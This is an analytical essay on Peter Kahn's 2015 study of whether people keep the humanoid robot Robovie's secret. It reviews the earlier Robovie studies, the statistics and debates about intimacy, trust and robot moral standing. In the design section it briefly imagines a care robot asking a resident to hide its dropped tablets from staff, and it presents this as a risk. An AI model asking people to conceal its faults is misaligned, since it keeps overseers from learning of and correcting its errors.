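# Peter H. Kahn Jr.'s study of whether people keep a humanoid robot's secret

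## The robot, the research group and the earlier interview studies

In *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* (2015), the psychologist Peter H. Kahn Jr. and six colleagues studied whether adults would keep a robot's secret. The humanoid robot Robovie gave participants a laboratory tour and told them in confidence about one of its failings. An experimenter then asked them about it directly while the robot was present. Most (59%) did not tell, which was not statistically different from the share who kept a human guide's secret. Few kept the secret when Robovie's social behaviour was much simpler.

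The experiment belongs to human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies how people and robots behave toward each other. Kahn had already worked in the field for more than a decade, and had relied heavily on what people say about robots.

### The laboratory and the robot

At the University of Washington in Seattle, Kahn ran the HINTS Lab, whose name stands for Human Interaction With Nature and Technological Systems. *Peter Kahn*, his profile page at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), lists the destruction of the natural world and the rapid growth of technology as the lab's two themes. Before he studied robots, Kahn studied moral development, or how children come to judge right and wrong. The 2015 study cites his 1988 paper with the psychologist Elliot Turiel on children's conceptions of trust.

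That background explains why the group favours long interviews. In *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, Kahn's doctoral student Gary (2014) writes that the main theorists of moral development, from Jean Piaget to Turiel, believed researchers should study moral reasoning more than emotion, intuition or behaviour. So an interviewer in this tradition asks whether an act was all right, and then why.

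Takayuki Kanda and Hiroshi Ishiguro developed the robot, Robovie, at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute (ATR) near Kyoto, Japan, and both co-authored Kahn's Robovie studies. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) list its hardware in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*: two jointed arms, a movable head and eyes, a wheeled base, ten touch sensors, two microphones, a camera with an all-round view and 24 ultrasonic sensors for detecting obstacles. Robovie could also work by itself, and had led groups of schoolchildren around the exhibits at the Osaka Science Museum.

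In the Seattle interview studies, a hidden person controlled Robovie over a wireless network, a method that HRI researchers call Wizard of Oz. Kahn and colleagues used this method so that Robovie could behave in ways it could not manage alone but some future robot could, and so that every participant got nearly the same session. The results therefore describe how people respond to a robot that seems autonomous and socially fluent, but they do not show that a Robovie running on its own software in 2012 would have had the same effect.

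### Psychological intimacy and interaction patterns

The subtitle of the 2015 paper contains the phrase "psychological intimacy", which the group had taken up five years earlier in a two-page conceptual paper, *Psychological intimacy with robots?* (Kahn, Ruckert and colleagues, 2010). The earlier paper starts from David Levy's book *Love + Sex with Robots*, which forecast that robots would transform human notions of love and sexuality. Kahn and his colleagues accept that the sexual part has already begun, since such products are on sale, and they expect an industry to grow because of the money involved. Their own subject is psychological intimacy, by which they mean a deep and meaningful personal relationship rather than physical closeness.

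Physical intimacy and depth in a relationship don't always occur together. In one of the group's later studies, 94% of children hugged Robovie when it asked them to, within a quarter of an hour of meeting it. The researchers classed the hug as "physical intimacy", but a hug on request may be little more than good manners. Keeping quiet about somebody's failing seems a better sign that a relationship has some depth, though it involves no touching.

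To get at that depth, the group used what it calls interaction patterns. Kahn, Freier and colleagues (2008), in *Design patterns for sociality in human-robot interaction*, borrowed the idea from Christopher Alexander, an architect who described good buildings as combinations of reusable design patterns. An interaction pattern is an essential feature of social life, described abstractly enough that people and robots can carry it out in many ways. The standard example is the introduction. Two people who meet may shake hands and exchange names, or bow, and both are recognisable as introductions.

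The 2008 paper proposed eight such patterns. By 2012 the group was combining nine of them in one 15-minute session and thirteen in another. A session started with a greeting and moved on to shared interests, a request for help and an awkward silence. Each step is slight on its own, but the group hoped that a plausible sequence would create something like an acquaintance.

It is harder to establish whether a given pattern captures something social. In *Validating characterizations of sociality in HRI*, Kahn offers five routes to validity (psychometric, literary, modelling, philosophical and structural) and complains that critics too often ask only for the psychometric kind. That is a fair point, but his approach leaves a lot to the designer's judgement.

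### Two interview studies

The group published two studies in 2012 that look like mirror images but concern different moral concepts. Something has moral standing if others can wrong it, not merely damage it. It has moral accountability if others can blame it for a harm it causes. An infant has moral standing but not moral accountability. Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues had already listed intrinsic moral value and moral accountability as separate measures of success in building humanlike robots in *Toward psychological benchmarks in the field of human–robot interaction* (2007).

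The study of moral standing grew out of conflicting results in earlier work on AIBO, a robot dog. In one study, only 12% of postings to AIBO discussion forums attributed moral standing to the dog, while in another, 76% of children did. Kahn and colleagues suspected that the questions put to the children were flawed. Children had said that it was not OK to throw AIBO in the garbage, but a child might say the same of an expensive computer only because throwing it out is wasteful.

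So the researchers staged a wrong against a robot that would be hard to confuse with wastefulness. Ninety children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, met Robovie one at a time. The robot showed the child a coral reef aquarium, asked for help moving a ball, complimented the child's shoes (but named the wrong colour) and played a guessing game. Then a second experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn and ordered it into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter led it in by the arm anyway. Each child was then interviewed for 50 minutes.

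Most of the children described Robovie in social terms, with 77% saying it could be their friend and 60% saying it had feelings. When asked whether it was alive, 38% would not settle on yes or no, which the group took as a hint that such robots may form a new category of being. 54% said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet, while 98% said this about a person in a similar situation. Every child thought it was all right to put a broom in one.

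"Not all right" can still mean many things, so the researchers applied stricter criteria from Turiel's theory. To count as a moral judgement, an answer had to meet three conditions:

- The child says the act was not all right.
- The child holds to this even for a faraway country where people put robots in closets all the time.
- The child justifies it by fairness to Robovie or by Robovie's welfare.

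Only 31% of the children met the criteria for Robovie, against 74% for a person. The criteria are demanding, excluding about a quarter of the children who objected on the person's behalf, but they excluded over 40% of those who objected on Robovie's. This suggests that some of the initial sympathy for Robovie had little moral reasoning behind it. The 15-year-olds were less warm toward Robovie than the younger children on nearly every question, though 60% of them still said it could be a friend.

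To study whether people hold a robot morally accountable, the researchers had the robot do the harm. *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports on 40 undergraduates who each took part in a 15-minute session ending in a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for finding seven items in two minutes. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) includes the script. The researchers had piloted the hunt so that everyone would find more than seven items, but Robovie, the scorekeeper, always announced five. The experimenter had left the room by then, so the student had to argue with the robot, which answered objections with lines like "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

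Gary told the University of Washington that most students argued with Robovie and some accused it of lying or cheating. In the interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They blamed it less than they would blame a human for the same error, but more than a vending machine that fails to give change. About half thought it was conscious and only about 30% thought it had emotions, according to Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*. Gary reports that 63% still said Robovie could generally be trusted, which is a little surprising from people whose robot partner's miscount had just lost them $20. Perhaps they took the miscount for a one-off error, or perhaps they understood "generally" to allow for exceptions.

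The numbers from both studies should be read with caution, because Robovie's scripts introduced the moral terms and some participants may have been repeating them. In the closet study, the robot complained of unfairness and hurt feelings, and 88% of the children later agreed with its complaint about the unfinished game. In the scavenger hunt, it told objecting students that it was responsible for the decision, shortly before an interviewer asked them how responsible the robot was.

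### What the interviews left open

In the closet interview, the researchers also asked the children whether they could trust Robovie with a secret. 57% said yes, including 60% of the 9- and 12-year-olds and half of the 15-year-olds. In the 2015 study, the robot instead tells a person a secret, and the researchers test whether the person keeps it.

The reversal matters because the children's answer to the secrets question is hard to interpret. In *Coding Manual for the “Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2010) describe coding the children's reasons for several questions, such as whether they liked shaking hands with Robovie, but for the secrets question they coded only the answer (yes, no, in-between or don't know). A child who said yes may have thought of Robovie as a loyal friend, or may have thought that a machine has nobody to tell. Neither explanation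 applies when a person keeps a robot's secret, because the person is not relying on the robot's discretion.

Interviews can distinguish a child who thinks the robot suffered from one who thinks the experimenter was rude, which video of the closet scene could not do. Kahn and colleagues complained that HRI research had paid too much attention to behaviour and too little to reasoning. But the answers depend on how the question is asked. Only 11% of the children said that a person cannot sell Robovie. When the interviewer described an Earth with robots and no humans, and asked whether it was all right for visiting aliens to sell Robovie, 63% said it was not. The difference may come from the alien scenario, or from asking what is *all right* instead of what a person *can* do.

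People may also only be playing along with the robot. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in a 2008 lecture that people treat robots like characters in a play, becoming really involved without really believing in them. Kahn and colleagues replied that the children kept to their views through a long interview, even though the interviewer sometimes challenged them, and that the way they treated Robovie matched what they said about it. They also cited work by their co-author Rachel Severson, who had asked children directly whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. The children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about the robot. This is decent evidence against ordinary make-believe, although it again relies on what children say.

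The group's claim that the children's behaviour agreed with what they said also has a weakness. More than half of the children told the interviewer that Robovie should not have gone into the closet, but coders recorded a minimal spoken response from 1% of them while it was happening and a fuller one from 3%. Remarks that children volunteered were counted separately, and at least one child did urge Robovie to finish its guess in the time left. A nine-year-old has good reasons not to contradict an adult in a laboratory, so the silence does not prove indifference. But the study did not show whether the children's concern for Robovie was strong enough to make them act.

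The children's response to the shoe compliment was closer to keeping a secret. Robovie got the colour wrong, and 58% of the children let the mistake pass. When the interviewer asked them why, 37% said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. One explained that they had only just met and a correction might embarrass the robot. Here children held something back, apparently for a social reason, but they gave up nothing by doing so, since nobody was asking them to speak up.

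When an experimenter asks directly, the participant has to either reveal the robot's secret or keep it from the experimenter, and researchers can count who tells. They can also run the same scene with a live human guide or a less sociable Robovie. In the 2012 studies, participants only imagined a human in Robovie's place, and neither study included a less sociable Robovie. But researchers no longer learn the participants' reasons. Someone may stay silent out of loyalty to the robot, because the question feels like a test, or from a general habit of keeping confidences.

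## The 2015 experiment and its results

Kahn and his co-authors published *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* in the proceedings of the 2015 HRI conference, which accepted 43 of the 169 papers submitted.

### The session

Eighty-one adults took part, and the interaction with the tour guide lasted 20 minutes. The tour led up to the guide's confession and request for secrecy, and then the experimenter asked the question.

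A failing is a sensible choice of secret because the main reason to keep quiet about it is to protect the guide. With a surprise party, people keep quiet for the sake of the person who will be surprised. In their abstract, the researchers put "personal" in quotation marks when describing Robovie's failing, presumably because it is odd to call anything about a robot personal.

Robovie was present when the experimenter asked the question, so anyone who revealed the secret did so in front of the robot that had confided in them. Wanting to spare Robovie would favour silence, while feeling watched might favour an honest answer to the experimenter. Broadbent (2016), in *Interactions With Robots*, describes research in which people rated a computer more highly when the computer itself asked for the rating, and other research in which people with an incentive to cheat were more honest beside a simple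 robot than alone.

The abstract omits the secret, the wording of the guide's request and of the experimenter's question, how the researchers assigned people to conditions, and how they scored an evasive answer. It also does not mention whether a hidden operator controlled Robovie, as in the earlier studies, or whether anyone interviewed the participants afterwards.

The results could depend a good deal on the scoring. A participant who says "I'd rather not tell you" protects the content of the secret but reveals that there is one. Another might claim not to remember, which could be true or a lie to protect Robovie's secret. A strict scorer and a lenient one could get different percentages from the same recordings, though this would distort comparisons between conditions only if evasive answers were more common in some than in others.

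### The three conditions

In the highly social robot condition, Robovie gave the tour. In the human guide condition, a person gave it in the same social way. In the rudimentary robot condition, the baseline, Robovie's social behaviour was much simpler. The guide asked for secrecy in all three conditions.

The human guide and the highly social robot behaved as similarly as possible, so the main difference between them was that one was a person and the other a robot. If people keep secrets only for other people, a far smaller percentage of participants should keep the robot's secret than the human's.

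The two versions of Robovie were the same robot with different manners. If people keep a secret simply because someone or something has asked them to, about the same percentage should keep it whether or not Robovie was good company on the tour. The percentages should also be close if people regard any robot's request as meaningless, but both would be low.

The 81 participants most likely took one tour each, because anyone who had already been asked about one guide's secret would have expected the question with the next guide. The abstract could also mean that all 81 took all three tours.

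### The percentages

| Condition | Kept the secret | Probable count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human guide | 67% | 18 of 27 | 48% to 81% |
| Highly social robot | 59% | 16 of 27 | 41% to 75% |
| Rudimentary robot | 11% | 3 of 27 | 4% to 28% |

Only the percentages come from the researchers. The counts are inferred from the fact that 81 people divide evenly into three groups of 27, and 18, 16 and 3 people out of 27 match the published figures. Slightly uneven groups would also fit (16 of 24, 17 of 29 and 3 of 28, for instance), but they would barely change what follows. The intervals in the table, which use Wilson's method for small groups, and all the calculations below are based on the inferred counts.

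Of the 27 people tested with the highly social robot, 16 (59%) kept its secret. The researchers describe this as a majority, which is correct for the people they tested, but the experiment does not establish that most similar people would keep such a robot's secret. Because the majority and the group were both small, the true share could plausibly be as low as 41%, the lower end of the 95% interval. This interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

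The human guide's figure is also lower than one might expect. A third of the participants told the experimenter the secret the guide had asked them to keep. The guide was presumably a stranger to them, and the person questioning them was running the study. The human condition therefore sets a fairly modest standard for Robovie to match. It measures the discretion people show toward a pleasant new acquaintance, and there is no reason to think they would reveal a close friend's secret as often.

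### Comparing the robot with the human

The difference between the human guide and the highly social robot comes to two people. A standard formula gives an approximate 95% interval for a difference between two groups:

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who kept the secret in the two conditions, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in each. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by luck from one sample to another. With the human guide as group 1 and the highly social robot as group 2:

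$$(0.667 - 0.593) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{27} + \frac{0.593 \times 0.407}{27}} = 0.074 \pm 0.257$$

The share of people who kept the secret was 7 percentage points higher for the human guide than for the robot, with an interval from about −18 to +33. A negative value would mean that people kept the robot's secret more often.

The interval includes zero, which is why the researchers found no statistically significant difference. If people kept both guides' secrets equally often, a gap at least this large would be common in experiments this small. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.78, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

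But the interval also includes a gap of 30 percentage points in the human's favour, which is a large difference. If three-quarters of people would keep a human guide's secret and only half would keep a robot's, an experiment with 27 people per condition would find no statistically significant difference at least half the time. Failing to find a difference in an experiment this small is therefore weak evidence that people keep robots' and humans' secrets at similar rates.

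To show that two groups behave alike, researchers can run an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the largest gap they would consider unimportant, say 10 points, then check whether the whole confidence interval around the observed gap (by convention a 90% interval) falls within that margin. At percentages like these, an experiment would need roughly 400 people per condition to have a good chance of showing equivalence. With 27 per condition, it could not have done so even if the two groups' percentages had been identical.

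Another problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the same behaviour can make a different impression when it comes from a person. A joke or a question about the visitor's interests may seem remarkable from a robot but ordinary from a human guide, or even a little stiff if the guide is following a script. If so, the human guide may have been less engaging than a person speaking freely, and the comparison would be biased in the robot's favour.

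The failing itself may not have been equivalent either. An experimenter in a robotics laboratory has a professional reason to want to know about a robot's fault, so participants might tell in order to be helpful, even if they felt as loyal to Robovie as to a person. That would lower the share who kept Robovie's secret. The size of the effect would depend on the failing, since a fault that needs repair gives people a better reason to speak up than an embarrassing habit does.

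### Comparing the two versions of Robovie

The difference between the two robot conditions comes to 13 people. The same formula gives:

$$(0.593 - 0.111) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.593 \times 0.407}{27} + \frac{0.111 \times 0.889}{27}} = 0.481 \pm 0.220$$

That is a gap of 48 percentage points, with an interval from about 26 to 70. The formula for this interval is somewhat crude when only three people in a group kept the secret, but Newcombe's method, which works better with small counts, gives a similar range of 23 to 66. Even at the bottom of either range, Robovie's manner made a substantial difference.

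Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0004 for this gap. Running several tests raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. The researchers cite a 1999 paper by Williams, Jones and Tukey on controlling that error, so they probably adjusted for it. The gap remains significant even under a strict correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by three for the three possible pairs of conditions. Six of the 16 people who kept the highly social robot's secret would have had to tell it before the difference stopped being significant at the uncorrected 0.05 threshold, so the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual participants.

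The contrast between the two robots is therefore the firmer of the experiment's two main results. The rudimentary robot also asked for secrecy, but about 24 of 27 people told the experimenter anyway, so the request alone does not explain why people protected the highly social Robovie.

Few people kept the secret after the rudimentary tour, so nearly everyone who took it evidently caught the secret and understood the experimenter's question. This makes it less likely that some of the people who seemed to be keeping the secret had missed it or misunderstood the question. It doesn't rule this out, since a livelier tour also gives people more to attend to and more to forget, but many people would have to have forgotten the secret to account for a gap of 48 points.

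Because the researchers changed a whole style of interaction at once, the contrast cannot identify which behaviour was responsible. They list "interaction patterns" among the paper's keywords, which suggests that they assembled the highly social tour from such patterns, as they had the 2012 sessions. Any one pattern might have produced most of the effect, or the effect might need several of them together. It might also come from something less interesting, such as how much Robovie talked, or whether it seemed intelligent enough to understand what a secret is.

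Researchers could find out by removing one behaviour at a time and seeing when the percentage drops. For a tour with ten behaviours, testing ten more versions with 27 people each would take 270 more participants, over three times as many as Kahn and his colleagues had. Even then, groups that small would reveal only large effects. Comparing one complete style with another was a reasonable way to begin, because it was the comparison most likely to show any effect.

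The experiment also had no human guide with a rudimentary manner, who would recite the facts of the tour and show no interest in the visitor, then confide a failing and ask for secrecy. If only about 11% of people kept that guide's secret, a sociable manner would seem to have much the same effect for humans and robots. If 50% or 60% did, people would seem to show any human a basic discretion that they show a robot only when it is sociable. The three conditions that Kahn and his colleagues ran are compatible with both possibilities, which imply quite different things about how people regard a robot.

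## What the authors concluded about intimacy and trust

Kahn and his co-authors wrote in *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* that their results suggest that as humanoid robots become more social, people "will form increasingly intimate and trusting psychological relationships with them." They then asked whether designers should encourage such intimacy at all.

### A forecast from one short encounter

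The conclusion is about the future, but the evidence comes from a 20-minute encounter with a single robot. Relationships usually take longer to develop, and a first meeting cannot show whether a visitor charmed by the robot would find it tedious after a month or grow fonder of it.

"Increasingly" is also a strong word for a comparison between two levels of social behaviour. More people kept the secret when Robovie was highly social (59%) than when it was rudimentary (11%), but two levels are too few to show whether even more people would keep it for a more social robot. This measure leaves little room for an increase, since only 67% kept the human guide's secret. To test whether relationships keep getting closer, researchers would need another measure, such as how often people come back to the robot or what they tell it about themselves.

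Some people have become attached to AI outside the laboratory. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes how users reacted in 2023 when the companion chatbot Replika lost its ability to hold erotic conversations. They were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for people whose "relationship" with their chatbot had begun before the change. This broadly fits the forecast, but Replika, unlike a humanoid robot, has no body.

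### Three meanings of trust

The word "trusting" in the conclusion could cover three different claims:

- People rely on the robot, for instance by following its directions or telling it their own secrets.
- People act as someone the robot can rely on.
- People believe that they owe the robot loyalty.

Keeping a robot's secret is direct evidence only of whether the robot can rely on people. A participant who stayed silent did what Robovie had asked but did not have to rely on Robovie for anything, and might have doubted everything it said on the tour.

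Other studies offer evidence that people rely on robots, and some of it is worrying. Berzuk and colleagues cite experiments in which robots got people to pour orange juice over a plant and to take a wrong turn in an evacuation scenario. Someone who follows a robot the wrong way is relying on it heavily but need not feel close to it. The children who told Kahn and colleagues that they could trust Robovie with a secret were also talking about relying on it.

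The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which the 2015 paper cites, helps to separate these claims by distinguishing trust from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, Baier remarks, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them. Trust, for Baier, means depending on someone's good will, typically by leaving something one values in that person's care. Confiding a secret is a clear case, because the listener could do harm with it.

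In the 2015 experiment, Robovie confided a secret to the participants. If Robovie cares about nothing, then on Baier's account it cannot trust anyone, so it did not trust the participants who kept its secret. Their conduct was still trustworthy. But "trusting relationships" suggests trust on both sides, and the experiment measured only how the humans behaved.

### Loyalty, belief and moral standing

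To find out whether people believe they owe a robot loyalty, researchers would have to ask them why they kept quiet, and whether telling would have wronged Robovie or only been awkward. The group's criteria from the closet study would work here too. Participants have made a moral judgement about Robovie if they think telling is wrong even in a country where everyone passes on robots' secrets, and if they justify this by fairness to Robovie or by its welfare. It would also help to know whether people still keep the secret after the laboratory has scrapped the robot, since loyalty to a friend does not normally end when the friend can no longer find out.

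Research on adults gives some reason to doubt that this belief is common. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told 156 adults about a boy who pushed someone called Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. Some read that Drew was a boy, others that he was a robot or a toy bear. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated the hurt to Drew at an average of 2.27 for the boy, 0.76 for the robot and 0.86 for the bear. They credited the robot with abilities such as memory and planning (1.79), but hardly at all with feelings such as fear and happiness (0.34).

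Those adults only read about a robot, whereas Kahn's participants had just spent 20 minutes with one. People can also wrong someone without hurting them, for example by breaking a confidence and never being found out. So the adults' answers do not rule out that Kahn's participants felt loyal to Robovie, but they suggest that many who kept its secret would not have said that telling could make it suffer.

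Even if every participant sincerely believed that Robovie was owed loyalty, that wouldn't show that it was. Reinecke and colleagues explicitly set aside whether artificial intelligence has moral standing, and their results with children show why that is wise. When 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard the same stories, they rated the hurt to the robot at 2.40, not far below the human's 2.78. But they also rated the hurt to the toy bear at 2.04, and that isn't evidence that toy bears can suffer. People can also make the opposite mistake, and have often denied moral standing to other humans.

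Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, associates Mark Coeckelbergh, John Danaher and David Gunkel with the view that we should respect people's relationships with robots much as we respect relationships between humans. If they are right, keeping a robot's secret may have some moral relevance as a sign that a relationship exists. But they still need a separate argument that such relationships deserve respect, because that doesn't follow from people keeping a robot's secret, however many do.

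### A new category of being?

In *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011), Kahn's group proposed that personified robots may represent a new ontological category, or basic kind of being. People would see a social robot as one unified thing, neither a living being nor a mere artefact, rather than as a machine with a few lifelike features added. Some children in the closet study fit this idea because they would not say whether Robovie was alive or not alive.

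If the hypothesis is correct, people might be developing a form of discretion specific to robots, rather than treating Robovie's secret like either a friend's secret or a fact about a machine. The 2015 percentages cannot show this, because they don't distinguish people who kept the secret out of friendship from those who kept it out of some new attitude toward robots.

The psychologist Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, doubts that robots are so exceptional. Plants, germs and spirits are also hard to place as either animate beings or inanimate objects, and people lived with all of them long before robots. Young children are known to have trouble classifying plants. Weisman also notes that older children and adults agree quite firmly that robots are non-living machines, yet are comfortable treating them as agents with goals and memories. Holding both views does not obviously require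 a new category.

Weisman suggests also asking what people think causes a thing to behave as it does or can affect it. Adults mostly explain robots' behaviour by psychological causes such as goals and perception, and children also use social ones such as relationships. Asking about causes seems more useful for the secret-keeping experiment, because whether someone protects Robovie probably depends less on what kind of thing they think it is than on whether they think exposure could embarrass it or damage its relationships. Weisman accepts that robots may be unusual in a new way, since people seem to regard them as animate in some senses and inanimate in others, whereas a ghost might be neither.

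Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022) tested part of the hypothesis in *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life*. If growing up with sociable technology changes how children classify things, children with more exposure should classify them differently from children with less. The researchers surveyed 143 American children aged 7 to 11 and their parents online. The children saw pictures of nine kinds of thing, including humans, cats, robots and computers, and ticked the ones they thought had each of 15 qualities. Five qualities were biological, five concerned intelligence, and five were psychological, such as being able to feel happy or sad.

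| Average number of qualities ticked (out of 5) | Biology | Intelligence | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.73 | 2.91 | 3.83 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Voice assistants | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Computers | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0.46 |

The children attributed a fair amount of intelligence to robots, but little psychology and less biology. Festerling and colleagues consider this compatible with the hypothesis, because the children separated qualities that normally go together in living things. But humanoid robots did not stand out much from other technology. Their intelligence score did not differ significantly from that of computers, nor did their psychology score from that of voice assistants. Exposure to voice assistants explained about 3% of the variation in how much psychology children attributed to technology, and practically none for biology or intelligence.

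This is a weak test of how people respond to a robot like Robovie, because the children looked at pictures instead of meeting a robot, and voice assistants have no bodies to move around in. The scores are also rather noisy, since even humans got credit for fewer than three of the five kinds of intelligence. Still, the hypothesis is about a change across a generation, and the study found little sign of one among children who had grown up with talking machines.

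The psychologist Herbert Clark, who had compared robots to characters in a play, later developed the comparison into a theory with the linguist Kerstin Fischer. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), they argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction, like a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. People know it is machinery but pretend to interact with the character it depicts. In one of their examples, a Danish woman raises her glass to a drinks robot that has said "Cheers!" to her in English, although the robot has no arms to raise a glass. She then turns to her companions and speaks Danish in front of it, which would be rude if it were a person.

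People can easily switch between these two perspectives, so Clark and Fischer can explain mixed answers about robots without a new category. Some commentators on their article argued that people do regard robots as a separate kind of being. The Robovie experiment does not settle the matter, because its participants may have kept a secret for a new kind of being or for a character they were happy to play along with.

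### Whether designers should seek intimacy

Kahn and his co-authors asked whether psychological intimacy with robots is desirable and, if so, in what contexts. They cite studies of a robotic weight-loss coach, robot seals at a care house for elderly people, and robotic animals for children with autism. Closeness could be useful in such settings. For example, a coach can do little for a client who stops coming or lies about what they ate, and people may find it easier to be honest with a coach they like.

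The evidence of benefit is mixed in quality. Berzuk and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with the risks, accept that one-sided attachments can improve people's sense of well-being. They also describe a study in which a boy with autism spent about 15 minutes with a small humanoid robot called NAO. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than he did in class, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one child in one short session, and the researchers who ran the session raised the risk of permanent attachment to the robot.

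In most of these settings, people would need to confide in the robot but would rarely need to keep its secrets, and keeping them could be dangerous. For example, a care robot might drop a resident's tablets and ask the resident not to tell the staff. The more the resident likes the robot, the less likely the staff may be to hear about the fault. Designers who want people to feel close to a robot should therefore at least make sure it never asks them to hide its failings from those responsible for it.

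Coggins objects to the idea that a robot can be a friend. Danaher and Coeckelbergh have argued that such friendships are possible, using what Coggins calls the performance account, which draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to acting. According to this account, human friends tell white lies and feign interest, and we cannot look into their minds to see whether they are sincere. If we still call them friends because they consistently act like friends, we should say the same of a robot that does so.

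Coggins replies that making a friend requires people to stop performing, at least for a moment. In the main example, a gay man who passes as straight at work decides to tell one colleague the truth, and the colleague keeps his secret. He could not have told it while keeping up the act, and Coggins argues that all friendships need some honest disclosure about one's own life. Robots have no experiences, so they have no life story to disclose, and anything they confide is fiction.

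The example closely resembles the 2015 experiment, in which the guide confides something personal and the visitor decides whether to protect it. By Coggins's standard, the people who kept Robovie's secret responded well to an offer of friendship that Robovie could not make. But the human guide's failing was probably scripted too, and if so, the guide was not making a genuine offer either.

Defenders of intimate robots can accept much of this argument and still disagree about design. A weight-loss coach does not have to be a friend to be worth confiding in, and people benefit from the warmth of nurses and teachers who are partly performing. A robot could also disclose something honest and useful to the listener, such as that it often mishears people in noisy rooms. Coggins would presumably say that this is not biography, because the robot never experienced mishearing anyone. Coggins's stronger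 claim, that robots can never have experiences to share, goes further than the evidence offered, which is about existing technology.

This reply does not answer Coggins's separate worry about privacy. Robots usually send what they learn to their manufacturers, and a friendly robot could coax people into revealing things that only someone who cares about them should hear. A confession like Robovie's would be a good way to start. Berzuk and colleagues cite a robot that persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. When a person confides in someone, both usually become a little vulnerable, and people may respond to a robot as if it were vulnerable too, even though it risks nothing.

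Berzuk and colleagues doubt that telling people how the robot works would be enough to solve this, even though people could then consent to the interaction or refuse it. Social cues such as gaze and movement trigger responses that may be biologically rooted, and people may be unable to resist these responses even when they know there are no thoughts or feelings behind the cues. Festerling and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment, children who had learned that a robot lacked human psychological capacities still placed it somewhere between humans and computers.

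But people can be influenced by a robot and still choose what to do. People who cry at films can still decide whether to watch them, and about 41% of those who met the highly social Robovie told its secret in front of it. Few people kept the rudimentary version's secret, which suggests that designers can also reduce the influence. Berzuk and colleagues themselves say the risks depend largely on a robot's design and the context in which it is used. This favours rules about what companies may use closeness for, such as selling things or collecting personal data, over a general ban on sociable robots.

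These replies work less well for children. *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots* (2015), which Jacqueline Kory Westlund and Cynthia Breazeal presented at a workshop of the same conference as the secret-keeping study, discusses two episodes from their field's studies with children, one involving children telling secrets to robots and the other involving deception about a robot's agency. The two problems can easily combine, because a child who tells a secret to a robot controlled by a hidden adult may be telling that adult without knowing it.

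Researchers can defend some of this deception. It lets them study robots that do not yet exist, and they can get the parents' permission beforehand, explain the set-up to the child afterwards and delete the recordings. A family that buys a robot gets no such explanation. Kory Westlund and Breazeal note that many of the same questions remain when robots become autonomous, and also arise for other vulnerable people. With no operator, there may be nobody listening as the child speaks, but the robot could still store what the child said or send it to a company.

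Strict confidentiality would not be a good solution either, because a child might tell the robot about abuse. The robot would then have to break its promise to the child or risk the child coming to harm. For this reason, many schools tell teachers not to promise pupils that they will keep a secret. Designers could apply the same rule to robots and also make sure that a robot never asks a child to keep a secret for it.

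## Other explanations and the experiments that test them

Kahn and his co-authors took the silence of most participants as a sign of a relationship with Robovie. But people may have kept quiet for other reasons, such as suspecting that a person was speaking through the robot, or being questioned in front of it. Any alternative explanation has to account for all three percentages in *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?*: 67% kept the human guide's secret, 59% the highly social robot's and 11% the rudimentary robot's. Most of the evidence on these explanations comes from experiments on related subjects such as cheating, promises and credit for ideas, so it applies only indirectly to secret-keeping.

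### Loyalty to a hidden operator

Some participants on the highly social tour may have found Robovie's conversation too good to be automated and suspected that a person in another room was supplying the words. They would then have had a person to protect, or at least one who would hear them break a confidence. The rudimentary Robovie would have aroused less suspicion, because simple behaviour is easy to program. This explanation fits the results, as it implies that participants were discreet only when they thought a person was behind the confession.

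One weakness of this explanation is that the secret was about Robovie's own failing, and an operator has little reason to mind if a visitor mentions a robot's fault. A participant shrewd enough to suspect an operator might also have guessed that the operator and the experimenter were colleagues, in which case the experimenter already knew the secret and telling it would do no harm.

Gary studied how people's beliefs about who controls Robovie affect their view of the robot. In one study, 80 adults watched a four-minute video of a person and Robovie working together on a design. Gary told half of them that the robot generated its own behaviour and the other half that someone controlled it remotely. The first group attributed more psychological agency to Robovie, which roughly means they saw it more as having a mind of its own. What people were told also affected how much credit they gave Robovie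 for its ideas, but this effect was no longer detectable once Gary accounted for how much agency they saw in the robot.

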